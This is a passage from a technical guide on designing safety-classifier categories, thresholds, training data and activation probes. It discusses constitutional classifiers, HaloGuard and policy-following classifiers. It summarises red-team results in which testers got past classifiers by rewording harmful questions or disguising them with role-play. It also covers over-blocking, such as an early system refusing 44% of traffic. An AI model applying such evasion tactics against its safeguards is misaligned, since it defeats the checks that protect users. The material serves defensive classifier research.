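| One threshold of 0.1 | 1,520 | 9,071 | 10,591 |
| One threshold of 0.001 | 8,720 | 971 | 9,691 |
| A separate threshold for each | 1,520 | 971 | 2,491 |

With a single threshold, blocking all 10,000 requests gives the lowest total loss, because missing nine weapons requests would add so much to it. Splitting the category cuts the total loss by about 74%, because it lets through 8,000 low-scoring household questions, 80 of them harmful, while still blocking everything about chemical weapons. If a missed weapons request added only 9 to the loss, both thresholds would be 0.1 and splitting would not reduce the loss.

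The saving depends on the system putting requests in the right subcategory. If it filed a third of the low-scoring weapons requests under household chemicals, three harmful ones would get through and the total would rise to 5,191. The looser treatment of household requests would also give people a reason to disguise weapons requests as household ones.

Assigning fine labels can be much harder than telling safe from unsafe. On a test set of 500 agent runs, half of them unsafe, one *AgentDoG* model classified runs as safe or unsafe with 92.8% accuracy. A sibling model trained to assign the fine labels correctly identified the source of the risk in 82.0% of unsafe runs, the resulting harm in 58.4% and the kind of failure in only 32.4%. That last figure is better than the roughly 7% expected from guessing among 14 kinds, but too low for an operator to safely give each kind its own threshold.

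Some of those errors probably occur because the categories overlap. In one example from the paper, a user asks an agent to send money to Zhang Wei. The agent finds three contacts with that name and picks the coworker without asking. This fits the definitions of both an unconfirmed action and flawed reasoning.

#### Different calibration

A merged category's scores can be accurate on average but wrong for every group within it. Suppose 1,000 requests each score 0.20, and 200 of them are harmful, which matches the score. Of these requests, 600 are about poisons, and 30% of those are harmful. The other 400 are about school laboratory work, and 5% of those are harmful. An operator who treats a miss as nine times as bad as a wrong block would set the threshold at 0.1 and block all 1,000. If the operator checked the two groups separately, they would let the laboratory questions through, accepting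 20 misses, which are as bad as 180 wrong blocks, to avoid 380 wrong blocks.

An operator can make this kind of split by correcting the scores for each subcategory, without a new detector. Alibaba's classifier makes this possible because it reports a category with a confidence score, the probability the model gave to the first token (roughly, the first word) of its output. This probability isn't necessarily calibrated, so the operator would still have to compare it with the actual share of harmful requests in each category.

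#### Different responses

Even if errors on each part are equally serious and the classifier is perfectly calibrated, splitting a category is useful when the system should handle each part differently. Seo and colleagues contrast "What is metformin?" with a patient's question about taking the drug during pregnancy. A chatbot can answer the general question from a drug database, but it needs the patient's medical history to answer the personal one. With a single category for "questions about medicines", the system would handle both the same way.

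MLCommons puts legal, medical and financial advice in one category, while S-Eval separates them. A single category is fine for a general chatbot that attaches the same kind of warning to all three, but not for a clinic, where medical advice has its own legal and ethical rules.

### The price of many detectors

Some systems run a separate yes-or-no detector for each category and block a request if any detector fires. If each of K detectors wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless requests, and their mistakes are independent, a harmless request passes all of them with probability 0.999^K. The system therefore blocks a fraction 1 − 0.999^K of harmless requests.

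| Number of detectors (K) | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 14 | 1.4% |
| 28 | 2.8% |
| 46 | 4.5% |
| 490 | 39% |

The last two rows use HaloGuard's numbers of policies and categories, though HaloGuard is a single classifier, not a set of independent detectors. To bring the overall share of harmless requests flagged by 490 independent detectors back to 0.1%, the operator would have to raise the thresholds until each detector flagged only about 2 harmless requests in a million. Each detector would then miss more of the harm it was supposed to catch.

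Real detectors are unlikely to make independent mistakes. Those for neighbouring categories often react to the same vocabulary, so their false alarms should overlap a good deal. The system would flag 0.1% of harmless requests if all 490 detectors flagged the same ones, and 49% if no two detectors ever flagged the same one. If the 490 behaved like 49 independent groups of ten identical detectors, it would flag 4.8%.

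Overlap between detectors has a drawback, because detectors that share false alarms probably share misses too. If two detectors each miss 30% of a set of harmful requests, together they miss 9% if their misses are independent, but 30% if they miss the same requests. The only reliable way to know the combined false alarm and miss rates is to run all the detectors on the same traffic.

A single classifier avoids the problem if the operator applies one threshold to the total probability of its harmful labels, as in the earlier property crime example. The operator can then set one false positive rate for the whole system, however many labels it has.

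### The evidence that more classes hurt accuracy

Seo and colleagues argue that a medical chatbot doesn't need to distinguish nine kinds of hate speech, because it will block all of them. By the reasoning above, they are right to merge categories that get the same response, as long as errors in those categories are similarly serious and calibration is similar. They also claim that unnecessary categories make the classifier worse, and they tested this.

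The experiment started with 20 TACOS classes of 100 training examples each and added toxic messages in two ways. The merged version had 100 toxic examples in a single class, while the split version had 100 in each of nine subclasses, or 900 in all. Five versions of BERT, a small and fairly old language model, were trained on each dataset. For scoring, any of the nine subclasses counted as "toxic".

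| Model | Toxic queries missed: split | Toxic queries missed: merged | Other queries misclassified: split | Other queries misclassified: merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| m-BERT | 9% | 18% | 32% | 22% |
| Ko-BERT | 7% | 9% | 30% | 17% |
| Kr-BERT | 5% | 8% | 23% | 17% |
| Klue-BERT | 2% | 7% | 23% | 14% |
| Km-BERT | 1% | 9% | 23% | 16% |

Merging raised overall accuracy in all five models, but the split models missed fewer toxic queries every time. With Km-BERT, the merged model missed 9% of them and the split model missed 1%. Seo and colleagues call the split models only slightly better at spotting toxicity, which understates that difference. A hospital that mainly wants to send patients to the right service should prefer the merged models, but one that mainly wants to stop abuse might not.

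The experiment can't show that subdivision caused either effect. Toxic messages made up 31% of the split training data and 5% of the merged data. A model trained on far more toxic examples will tend to predict "toxic" more often, which would explain the fewer misses and at least some of the extra errors elsewhere. A fair test would train the merged version on the same 900 messages, grouped into one class.

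Another of their experiments does separate the number of classes from the amount of data. They trained the same models on 8 classes with 200 examples each, and then on all 21 classes. Accuracy fell by 0.4 to 6 percentage points when each of the 21 classes had 200 examples, and by 7 to 22 points when the total stayed at about 1,600 examples, or about 75 per class. Most of the loss therefore came from having fewer examples per class. The extra 13 classes also covered new kinds of query, so the experiment didn't test only the effect of splitting categories.

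The studies cited as evidence that extra classes hurt performance support a narrower claim. In *Transfer Learning Robustness in Multi-Class Categorization*, Liu and Wangperawong (2019) sorted Amazon product descriptions into up to 20 categories, with 5,000 examples of each. Performance fell by about 1% for every category they added. But each addition was a new kind of product, so the range of products grew along with the number of categories. They also scored the exact category, so confusing "beauty" with "health and personal care" counted as an error, even though it would make no difference to a filter that blocked both.

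Forster, Schulz and colleagues (2024), in *The Right Model for the Job*, tested several methods on legal documents while varying how many of the most common labels they included. Performance dropped sharply between 5 and 20 labels and more gradually after that. With 200 labels and 2,000 or fewer training documents, two of the models failed to learn and applied most labels to almost every document, which in a safety filter would mean blocking nearly everything.

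Two more of the cited papers are less relevant. Zhu, Cao and colleagues (2023) show in *Text as Image* that some image classifiers need more memory and training time as the number of labels grows. In *Automated Utterance Labeling of Conversations Using Natural Language Processing*, Laricheva, Zhang and colleagues (2022) list the large number of classes as one difficulty in labelling psychological conversations, and propose arranging the labels in a hierarchy.

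Choosing the right label from a longer list is harder, especially with few examples of each label, which is a good reason to test fine labels before relying on them at run time. It gives much less reason to expect worse verdicts from a classifier whose fine labels the operator combines at the end.

### Where annotators stop agreeing

A classifier can't reliably learn a distinction that its annotators can't draw. Seo and colleagues noticed that many of their models' mistakes were on queries that the human annotators had argued about at length, for example over whether a medical question needed an outside source.

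Agreement tends to fall as categories get finer, partly because two people who choose the same subcategory have also chosen the same parent, so they can't agree more often on subcategories than on parents. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, can also fall. *Artificial intelligence exceeds humans in epidemiological job coding* reports that when experts assigned job descriptions to a four-level hierarchy of occupations, kappa ranged from 0.59 to 0.76 at the top level and from 0.40 to 0.56 at the fourth. The drop could be larger or smaller for safety labels, since occupations rarely involve hidden intent.

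Agreement also varies between safety categories at the same level. *IndicSafe* (2026) compared an AI judge with human annotators on prompts in South Asian languages. Kappa was 0.71 for harmful instructions, 0.66 for offensive or hateful speech and 0.56 for a category of deliberately ambiguous prompts. An operator might reasonably split harmful instructions further and keep the ambiguous prompts as one category.

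Disagreement over which sibling category applies is much less serious than disagreement over whether a message is harmful. If two annotators argue over whether a message is "cyberbullying" or "abusive curses", a filter that blocks both still gets the right answer. In its labelling, *SingGuard* discarded examples when its checks disagreed about whether they were safe, but sent them back as hard cases when the checks disagreed only about the category. However, some of the discarded examples may be the ones that show a classifier where the boundary between safe and unsafe lies.

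### Subgroups hidden inside a coarse label

The best argument against merging is that a coarse label can hide a serious weakness. In 2020, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues popularised the name "hidden stratification" for this problem in medical imaging. In their well-known example, a detector for collapsed lungs had good overall accuracy but worked much better on patients who already had a chest drain, the usual treatment, than on untreated patients, the ones doctors most needed it to find.

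A safety category's overall catch rate can hide poor performance on one type of content within it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fraud category contains 900 phishing messages and 100 investment scams. A filter that catches 95% of the phishing and 40% of the scams has an overall catch rate of 89.5%, even though it misses most of the scams.

*RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) contains evidence that classifiers differ in how often they flag particular kinds of harm. It compares three automated judges' flag rates on the same model responses, broken down by subcategory. One judge, ShieldGemma, flagged far fewer responses about cyberattacks and financial crime than about chemical weapons, radiological weapons and explosives. Overall agreement between pairs of judges ranged from a kappa of 0.47 to 0.66. We can't tell from the flag rates alone which judge was right, but an operator who chose between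 them using one "unsafe" score could end up with a weak cybersecurity filter without realising it.

Merging the subclasses of hate speech, as TACOS does, can hide differences in how well each is detected. A hospital chatbot may respond to all nine subclasses in the same way and still catch abuse of one group far less often than abuse of another. The hospital can block all nine under a single label but keep them separate in its test data to reveal such gaps. Each subclass then needs enough test items of its own, which limits how many are worth tracking.

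### A procedure for splitting and merging

An operator can apply these considerations in roughly this order:

1. List what the system can do with a request, such as answer it, add a warning, pass it to a person or block it. Separate requests that need different treatment, and start with everything else merged.
2. For each category, estimate how many wrong blocks would be as bad as one miss. If the answer differs widely between two parts, work out both thresholds and count how many real requests fall between them. Split only if there are enough to matter.
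3. Ask at least two people to label the same few hundred requests using the draft definitions. Merge sibling categories that they keep confusing if both get the same treatment. If they disagree about whether requests are harmful at all, rewrite the definition, because merging won't help.
4. Run the existing detector and compare its scores with the real share of harmful requests in each proposed subcategory. Where they differ, correct the scores before paying for a new detector.
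5. Test how often the system puts requests in the right subcategory, paying most attention to dangerous requests that end up under a looser threshold. If this happens often, merge the two and use the stricter threshold, or send uncertain cases to a person.
6. Measure false alarms for all the detectors together on harmless traffic. If there are too many, merge the detectors that add many false alarms and few catches.
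7. Keep the fine labels in the training and test data even after merging the output. An operator can combine old labels in seconds, but splitting a category that nobody subdivided means labelling every example again.

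## Training a text classifier on fine categories

A classifier that learns thousands of subcategories needs harmful and harmless examples of each one, more than most operators could collect from real users or pay people to write. Developers can instead give a language model the policy as instructions for writing the examples. The policy then has to describe what to allow in as much detail as what to block, because the model writes examples only of what the policy mentions.

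### From a written policy to training data

Anthropic's researchers introduced this method in January 2025. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, call the written policy a constitution and the result a constitutional classifier. Their published example blocks help with chemical weapons, and they built it in six steps:

1. They listed what to block. This covered acquiring, producing or weaponising any Schedule 1 chemical, the class that the Chemical Weapons Convention controls most tightly, and getting round the controls on buying such chemicals.
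2. They listed what to allow, from school chemistry and cleaning products to gardening advice.
3. A language model without safety training wrote requests on the listed topics, then harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removed any refusals.
4. They translated, paraphrased and disguised the examples without changing their meaning, so that the classifier would see the same idea in many forms.
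5. They trained one classifier on requests and another on answers. The answer classifier updates its score after every token, so the system can stop a harmful answer partway through.
6. They chose the thresholds that caught the most attacks while keeping false positives under fixed limits on harmless test conversations.

The list of what to allow includes creating a bomb, a fake ID and a phishing scam. These requests are "harmless" only in the sense that they fall outside the chemical weapons category, and other safeguards have to deal with them. Including them trains the classifier to distinguish chemical weapons from other dangerous subjects. Without them, it could learn to flag anything that sounds criminal.

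Sharma and colleagues also ran ablations, which remove one ingredient and retrain the classifier to see what changes. They kept a general pool of harmless conversations and removed only the examples written from the list of what to allow. Including those examples improved the classifier's detection of attacks by more than 40%. Harmless examples help the classifier catch attacks by allowing a lower threshold. If the classifier gives ordinary chemistry questions high scores, the operator has to raise the threshold to avoid blocking them, and more attacks then score below it.

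They also removed parts of the list separately: harmless chemistry, harmful subjects other than chemistry, and harmless subjects other than chemistry. Performance dropped each time, especially for the answer classifier. This is good evidence for describing the harmless side of a category in detail. They didn't test the harmful side in the same way, so the experiment doesn't show whether dividing chemical weapons into more subcategories would have helped.

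An early version of the system, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's Claude.ai. The chemical weapons version raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points. Between the two versions, the researchers wrote a much longer list of what to allow, but they also changed the thresholds, the amount of training data and how they varied it. When they applied the improved method to a wider constitution again, the false positive rate was about 1.74%. The wider scope could explain why this is higher than 0.38 points, but the researchers didn't set out to test scope and the thresholds may have differed.

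The classifiers also blocked harmless chemistry conversations far more often than the 0.38-point average. Among those from real users, they blocked 3.4% on top of the 3.6% that the model already refused. They flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in a general knowledge exam, but 26% of those in a harder, graduate-level one. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the classifiers weren't good enough at advanced chemistry, and larger classifiers did flag fewer of these questions while catching as many attacks. The list of what to allow may also be partly responsible, because many of its chemistry entries are about school lessons, household products and food, and far fewer cover a professional chemist's work. One possible remedy is to describe harmless topics in more detail, as Anthropic did for biology in 2026 when it retrained Fable 5's filter.

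### Judging the answer together with the request

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe Anthropic's next version in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They found that attackers could get past a system that judged requests and answers separately, because some harmful answers look innocent without the request. They replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer alongside the request. They generated the training data from a constitution, as before.

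Testers tried to get detailed answers to eight dangerous questions. The researchers counted an attack as a serious weakness if it got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives. Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts on the older design and 2 in 226,000 on the exchange classifier, about half as many per attempt. The exchange classifier used 50% more compute, so the researchers put a classifier that needs less compute in front of it to screen all traffic. The final version uses an activation monitor for that first stage and needs about a fortieth as much compute as the exchange classifier alone.

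Testers found only one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts on the final version. This result is encouraging, but one weakness is too few to rank the systems with confidence. If the final version had the same rate of serious weaknesses as the older design, testers would have found 3.7 on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. Differences in the testers' skill and in the questions add more uncertainty.

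The final version flagged 0.05% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic during a month in which Anthropic recorded the flags without acting on them. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with the 0.38% from the 2025 paper, which would be a drop of 87%. But their comparison table gives 0.073% for the older design, which makes the drop only about a third. The two intermediate versions flagged less, 0.038% and 0.036%. Some of the flagged requests were presumably harmful, so none of these figures is a false positive rate.

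The system improved without a finer taxonomy. Before splitting categories, an operator whose classifier misses harmful exchanges should check whether the classifier's input includes enough of the conversation.

### HaloGuard's matched pairs

*HaloGuard 1.0*, published in July 2026, applies the constitutional method to the far larger taxonomy described earlier, which has 46 policies, 2,940 subcategories and 75 output labels. The classifier reads only requests, so it can't catch a harmful answer to an innocent-looking question.

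The developers use the subcategories to generate matched pairs. For example, one subcategory of arson covers choosing and using flammable substances. Its entry in the policy lists terms that both arsonists and innocent people use, such as "accelerant" and "pour pattern". It also lists the legitimate topics that a classifier is most likely to confuse with arson, including fire investigation reports, forensic tests for accelerants and lighting campfires.

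A language model then writes a harmful request and a harmless one together, keeping the same topic and tone and as much of the vocabulary as it can. The harmful request might ask how to burn down a building with an accelerant, and the harmless one how investigators find out that someone used an accelerant. Because "accelerant" appears in both, the classifier can no longer pick the right label from that word alone.

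The policy also specifies how to vary the requests. For this subcategory, it lists three ways of asking, three levels of detail and three formats, which makes 27 combinations. The developers add the same disguises, such as role-play, to harmful and harmless requests. Otherwise, the classifier could learn to treat role-play as a sign of harm.

Every harmful subcategory must have a harmless counterpart, or the software that assembles the data reports an error. Each counterpart takes one of nine legitimate angles, such as law, history, journalism, forensics or law enforcement, and refers to real cases, laws or organisations. During development, the developers found and corrected mistakes in about 3% of these references.

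This may leave a gap, because people often ask about dangerous things without giving a scholarly or professional reason. Someone who has just watched a crime drama might ask what an accelerant is. If most of the harmless twins read as if a lawyer or an investigator wrote them, the classifier could learn to treat that style as a sign of harmlessness instead of detecting intent. The developers added educational and research excuses to harmful requests, which should reduce the problem, but they published no test of whether it does.

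Matched pairs also need reliable labels. For their chemical weapons classifier, Sharma and colleagues left out the examples from automated attacks because the supposedly harmless ones were too close to the harmful categories and added noise. HaloGuard's developers generate harmless examples close to the boundary, so they depend on language models to reject or rewrite any that give real operational help. If those checks fail, the classifier learns to treat a harmful request as safe.

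The final collection has 1,259,451 examples:

| Kind of example | Share | What it teaches |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 35.0% | What to block |
| Boundary: harmless but close to a harmful subcategory | 47.9% | Not to block a request for its topic or vocabulary |
| Ordinary: cooking, homework, programming and so on | 17.2% | Not to block everyday requests that seem unusual |

Nearly two thirds of the examples are harmless. The boundary and ordinary examples address different mistakes. A classifier might handle questions about arson investigation well and still block an angry complaint about a late parcel, because its training included no harmless angry messages.

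The developers keep each pair, with all its translations and variations, entirely in the training data or entirely in the test data. If the harmful request were in the training data and its counterpart in the test data, the classifier might recognise the topic from training, and the test would no longer measure whether it had learned to recognise intent. Any operator who uses matched pairs should do the same.

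After training, the developers set a separate threshold for each of the 75 labels, so they can favour catching harm in dangerous categories and avoiding false alarms in mostly legitimate ones. This fits the earlier rule that categories need separate thresholds when they differ in how serious their errors are. Setting thresholds for all 2,940 subcategories would be impractical, because the evaluation data has 21,710 examples, about 290 per label but only about 7 per subcategory.

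### When only the harmful examples were translated

A classifier can easily learn the wrong distinction. An early version of HaloGuard learned to treat Chinese script as a sign of danger because its developers had translated the harmful examples into other languages but not the harmless ones, so nearly all the Chinese in the training data was harmful. It flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with almost complete confidence.

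The developers fixed this by translating both halves of each pair, so that every language has harmful and harmless examples. Changing the subcategories would not have helped, because the mistake was about language and the taxonomy covers only subject matter. An operator should check for the same problem with anything else that might correlate with the labels, such as length, politeness or the presence of computer code.

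The fix worked better for some languages than for others. In a multilingual test, the smaller HaloGuard model flagged 22.1% of harmless prompts in English and 22.5% in Chinese, Japanese and Korean, but 68.5% in Indic languages such as Hindi and 62.7% in Southeast Asian languages. Rates that high would make it unusable for many people.

The developers partly blame a shortage of harmful examples, which make up 28.7% of the Indic data and 30.1% of the Southeast Asian data, compared with 45.4% of the English data. But the share is even lower for Chinese, Japanese and Korean, at 25.4%, which counts against this explanation. Poor translation or the base model's weaker grasp of the Indic and Southeast Asian languages might be responsible, but the developers report no test of either.

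### How good is HaloGuard?

The developers trained two models, with 0.8 billion and 4 billion parameters, and tested them on seven public collections of prompts. They report the results as F1, a score out of 100 that combines precision and the share of harmful items caught.

The 0.8-billion-parameter model had an average F1 of 90.9, a false positive rate of 4.3% and a false negative rate of 9.5%. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the abstract gives an F1 of 92.0 and a false positive rate of 3.5%, and a later table adds a false negative rate of 9.6%, but another table gives 4.7% false positives and 7.7% false negatives. The larger model is therefore better than the smaller one at avoiding false alarms according to the first set of figures, but better at catching harm according to the second.

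The developers are from Astroware AI, which released HaloGuard, and the Karunya Institute of Technology and Sciences in India. Astroware has an interest in making its classifier look good, so the comparisons deserve a closer look, but the models are openly available, so others can check them.

| Test collection | HaloGuard 0.8B, F1 | Best other open classifier, F1 | Developers list training data from the same source |
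|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 83.7 | 81.0 | No |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100.0 | 100.0 | No |
| HarmBench | 98.7 | 100.0 | No |
| Aegis | 86.7 | 91.4 | Yes |
| Aegis 2.0 | 87.9 | 86.8 | Yes |
| ToxicChat | 83.5 | 75.6 | Yes |
| WildGuardTest | 95.9 | 88.9 | Yes |

HaloGuard's largest leads are on ToxicChat and WildGuardTest. Its developers trained it on the published training portions of both, though not the test portions, and a classifier usually does better on prompts that resemble its training data. That doesn't explain all of HaloGuard's advantage, because its smaller model still averages about 3 points more than PolyGuard-Qwen, the competitor with the best overall average, on the three collections with no listed training data. That lead comes entirely from OpenAI Moderation, since the two classifiers tie on the other two collections.

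The comparison also depends on the competitors' settings. HaloGuard's developers report a ToxicChat F1 of 69.5 for the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard, an open classifier. *YuFeng-XGuard* reports 63.4 for the same classifier in strict mode and 81.9 in loose mode. HaloGuard's smaller model beats the loose-mode score by less than 2 points.

HaloGuard's developers also argue that its true error rates are lower than the measured ones, because the public collections contain wrong labels. They reviewed 1,420 of the classifier's apparent mistakes and judged that the label was wrong in 51.5% of them, and in 77% of the apparent misses. One prompt labelled harmful, for example, was a request for "a plan for world domination". Correcting the labels lowers the smaller model's false negative rate from 9.5% to 3.1%.

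The review favours HaloGuard, although some of those labels do look silly. The developers judged the disputed prompts by their own constitution, which they had also used to train the classifier. They reviewed only cases where the classifier and the collection disagreed, so a prompt that both got wrong still counts as a success. The corrected figure therefore mostly measures how well HaloGuard follows the developers' constitution. The developers did accept that 97% of the false alarms they reviewed were real mistakes.

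### Did the 2,940 subcategories help?

The developers say they use such fine categories partly because a language model given only a broad instruction, such as "write requests about violence", tends to produce a few obvious kinds, while narrower instructions make it cover unusual ones. They also say fine categories let them find where a classifier fails and give it more examples there. These reasons are plausible, though the paper has no results by subcategory.

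They also claim that a harmful category has to be narrow before anyone can define its harmless counterpart. "Violence" as a whole has no single natural opposite, but a developer can build matched pairs from individual requests. Xue and colleagues did this by removing the harmful part of each request, without needing a taxonomy. A fine taxonomy makes it easier to check that the pairs cover a whole subject, but a developer could still label the two requests in every pair just "violence, harmful" and "violence, harmless".

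The paper identifies three risks of fine categories, along with a remedy for each:

- **Too few examples.** The developers set a target number for each subcategory and repeat examples from the smaller ones. The collection averages about 430 examples per subcategory, but only about 160 of them are in English. Repeating examples gives a rare subcategory more weight without showing the classifier any new wording, so it could still learn the phrasing instead of the harm.
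- **Inconsistent boundaries.** Two neighbouring subcategories might treat similar requests differently. The lists of easily confused subjects help, as does a risk level for each policy. Policies on biological weapons allow only a narrow range of related requests, for instance, while those on fraud allow a much wider one.
- **Wrong labels.** The developers limit the damage by reducing the final decision to safe or unsafe and having a language model check the examples. A request in the wrong subcategory then does little harm if its verdict is right.

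No experiment in the paper isolates the effect of the number of categories. HaloGuard also differs from its competitors in its matched pairs, amount and style of training data, languages and starting model, so its good results could come from any of these differences.

Other evidence suggests that matched pairs and the amount of data might be enough without finer categories. Sharma and colleagues improved detection by adding examples from their list of allowed content, and again by using more training data, without dividing the harmful category further. Schwarz greatly improved detectors by training them on matched pairs. Nobody has shown a similar benefit from dividing a safety classifier's harmful category into more subcategories while keeping everything else the same.

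The developers could separate the effect of the subcategories from that of the matched pairs by training four versions of the classifier. They would generate the data from either 46 policies or 2,940 subcategories, with or without matched pairs, and use the same number of examples each time. They would then compare the versions at the same false positive rate. Until someone runs this test, HaloGuard is evidence that a classifier with a very fine taxonomy can work well, but whether the taxonomy is the reason remains unknown.

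### Classifiers that read the definitions

HaloGuard's categories are fixed once training ends, so its developers have to produce new data and retrain if the policy changes. Some other classifiers take category definitions as part of their input, so an operator only has to edit a few sentences.

A classifier that reads category definitions may not follow them. If it has always seen weapons requests labelled unsafe, it may keep flagging them even when a new definition allows them. Developers therefore train these classifiers on the same content under different rules. For Alibaba's YuFeng-XGuard, a language model writes rules that add, widen or narrow a category, often so that the correct label changes. A model then judges the content again using only the new rule, and another model discards examples where the judgement doesn't follow from that rule.

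*SingGuard* describes a similar method at Ant Group. The developers also vary how they present the rules, giving the classifier the whole taxonomy, a single rule, or the same rules with different titles. This discourages it from relying on familiar category names.

These classifiers are most useful to operators whose rules change often. A shopping site could ban a new type of product the same day. In one example from Alibaba, the operator adds a category for prohibited goods that includes hunting tools, and the classifier then flags a request for marketing points about a mousetrap that can also catch weasels. The example also shows that a classifier may apply a definition loosely, since few people would call a mousetrap a hunting tool.

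Putting a category's definition in the input avoids retraining, but this may save only a modest amount of time for a small classifier. HaloGuard's 0.8-billion-parameter model took eight hours to train on two high-end processors, and the 4-billion-parameter one took 31. A definition in the input also avoids the work of writing and checking new examples, which probably takes longer than the training.

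A classifier takes time to read category definitions on every request, so they have to be fairly short. If each of HaloGuard's 2,940 subcategories had a 40-word definition, the full set would be almost 118,000 words long. Alibaba's classifier learned the meanings of its 28 built-in categories in training, so Alibaba gives it only their names and adds full definitions just for the categories an operator changes. The smaller, faster version didn't get the larger one's training on changing rules.

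Reasoning through the rules takes longer still. SingGuard's slow mode checks every rule in turn and explains the result, while its fast mode answers immediately. Its hybrid mode gives a quick verdict first and goes on to reason only if the classifier's confidence is below a threshold.

Reading rules from the input also makes operator mistakes more serious. SingGuard checks content only against the rules it receives, so it may label dangerous content "safe" if no active rule covers it. An operator who replaces the standard list with three rules about shopping could lose protection against anything those rules don't cover.

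### How well they follow a changed definition

Alibaba tested its classifier on a new category for a shopping site and on existing categories whose scope had grown or shrunk. It compared the classifier with OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, an open model that also follows written policies, and with Qwen3, a family of general-purpose models.

| Model | New category: violations caught | New category: precision | Changed scope: violations caught | Changed scope: precision |
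|---|---|---|---|---|
| YuFeng-XGuard (8B) | 84% | 99% | 89% | 65% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (20B) | 64% | 99% | 95% | 52% |
| Qwen3-8B, no reasoning | 32% | 99% | 4% | 50% |
| Qwen3-8B, with reasoning | 86% | 100% | 96% | 56% |
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 91% | 99% | 96% | 64% |

With the new category, almost everything the models flagged broke the rule, though some models missed many violations. When the scope of an existing category changed, between a third and a half of the items they flagged were permitted. If half the test items broke the changed rules, YuFeng-XGuard would have flagged about 48% of the permitted items and gpt-oss-safeguard about 88%, false positive rates high enough to make the change in scope nearly pointless.

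One likely reason is that a new category doesn't conflict with anything the model has learned, while a narrower version of an old category does. Sharma and colleagues found something similar when they built classifiers from different versions of the same model. Versions with earlier training in helpfulness and safety did worse than the version without it, probably because that training had already shaped what they classify as harmful. The two Alibaba tests may also differ in difficulty, so this effect may not explain the whole gap between them.

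Alibaba designed the tests, so its figures for gpt-oss-safeguard, a competitor's product, need independent confirmation. Even in these tests, Qwen3-32B with reasoning did about as well as YuFeng-XGuard or better without any special training. YuFeng-XGuard's main advantage is that it gives its verdict in a single token instead of reasoning first.

In its developers' tests, the SingGuard classifier had an overall accuracy of 74.15% when the rules changed, compared with 64.65% for Qwen3-VL-8B, a general-purpose model that reads text and images. The training helped, but the classifier still got about a quarter of the cases wrong.

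Putting definitions in the input is therefore a reasonable way to add a category quickly. It is less dependable for moving the boundary of an existing category, for example to allow questions about finding software vulnerabilities but not about exploiting them. An operator who moves a boundary this way should test requests on both sides of it, and retrain the classifier if it keeps applying the old boundary.

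### Wordings and subcategories left out of training

To test whether narrow categories miss reworded requests, researchers need wordings that the classifier hasn't seen. Sharma and colleagues tested their chemical weapons classifiers on 5,681 attacks that used disguises absent from the training data. The protected system refused more than 95% of such attempts, compared with 14% without the classifiers. Training on more kinds of variation generally improved detection.

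The classifier that reads answers did better on attacks with unfamiliar disguises than on attacks with familiar ones. Sharma and colleagues point out that a new disguise changes the request but may barely change the answer. They also suspect that some attacks produced strange answers that were easier to spot. Either way, an operator worried about reworded requests may gain more by checking the answers than by redrawing the categories.

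Even with a broad category, some harmful requests get through when they are reworded. The early system refused 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it far too cautious for normal use. Yet when outsiders attacked it, one of their two most successful approaches was to reword harmful questions so that they sounded innocent. Nobody got it to answer all ten of the dangerous questions, and many of the answers the attackers did get were of little use.

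Success also varied widely within the category. Only 4 reports got a reasonably detailed answer to the hardest question, while more than 30 got one to the easiest. An average for the whole category would hide this, which is another reason to keep fine labels in the test data.

These tests held out some wordings from training, but not whole subcategories. HaloGuard's developers kept all versions of an example together in either the training or the test data, but other examples from the same subcategory could appear in the other set. Alibaba's shopping test comes closer to testing an unseen subcategory, because it used a category outside the standard taxonomy. But the classifier received a definition of that category and had trained on many invented ones, which is help that a classifier with fixed labels wouldn't get.

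None of these studies compares broad and narrow labels on a kind of harm missing from training. A developer could do this by removing every arson example from HaloGuard's data and training two classifiers on the rest, one with a single label for violence and the other with separate labels for its subcategories. Both should be set to the same false positive rate. If narrow labels cause misses, the second classifier should catch fewer arson requests, especially reworded ones. Training the smaller model takes only eight hours, so the developer could repeat the experiment with a different subcategory left out each time.

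## Choosing categories for a monitor that reads activations

An activation monitor, or probe, also gets its categories from labelled examples. Whoever trains it has to decide what it should detect and how much text each label applies to.

### How labelled text becomes a probe

A developer starts with texts labelled harmful or harmless, runs each one through the language model and saves the activations, often from a middle layer. The activations for each token are a long list of numbers. The developer then trains the probe on these lists, leaving the language model unchanged.

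The simplest kind is a linear probe. In the version that Kramár and colleagues use as a baseline, the score for a text is:

**z = b + (1/n) × Σ w·x_j**

Here x_j is the list of activations at token j, n is the number of tokens, w contains one weight for each activation, and b is a constant. To compute w·x_j, we multiply each activation by its weight and add up the results. The formula p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns the score z into a probability of harm.

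Training looks for the w and b that give the lowest total cross-entropy loss. For one example, the loss is:

**loss = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]**

The label y is 1 for a harmful text and 0 for a harmless one. If the probe gives a harmful text a probability of 0.9, the loss is 0.11. If it gives a probability of 0.1, the loss is 2.3, so confident mistakes raise the loss sharply.

Neither formula defines harm. If w and b start at zero, every example starts with p = 0.5. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, the first training step then moves w in the direction of the average harmful activation minus the average harmless one. The subtraction cancels whatever the two groups have in common, so w includes every difference between them, whether or not it has to do with harm.

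Suppose, for illustration, that each text has only two activations, one for locks and one for taking things without permission.

| Request | Locks | Without permission |
|---|---|---|
| Burglar asks how to break into a filing cabinet | 1 | 1 |
| Office worker asks how to open a filing cabinet | 1 | 0 |
| Cook asks for a recipe | 0 | 0 |

If the harmless training example is the recipe, the difference is (1, 1). With those weights, the burglar scores 2, the recipe 0 and the office worker 1, only for mentioning a locked cabinet. If the harmless example is the office worker, the difference is (0, 1), and the office worker scores 0. The probe learns a different concept in each case, even though the category's name and harmful example are the same.

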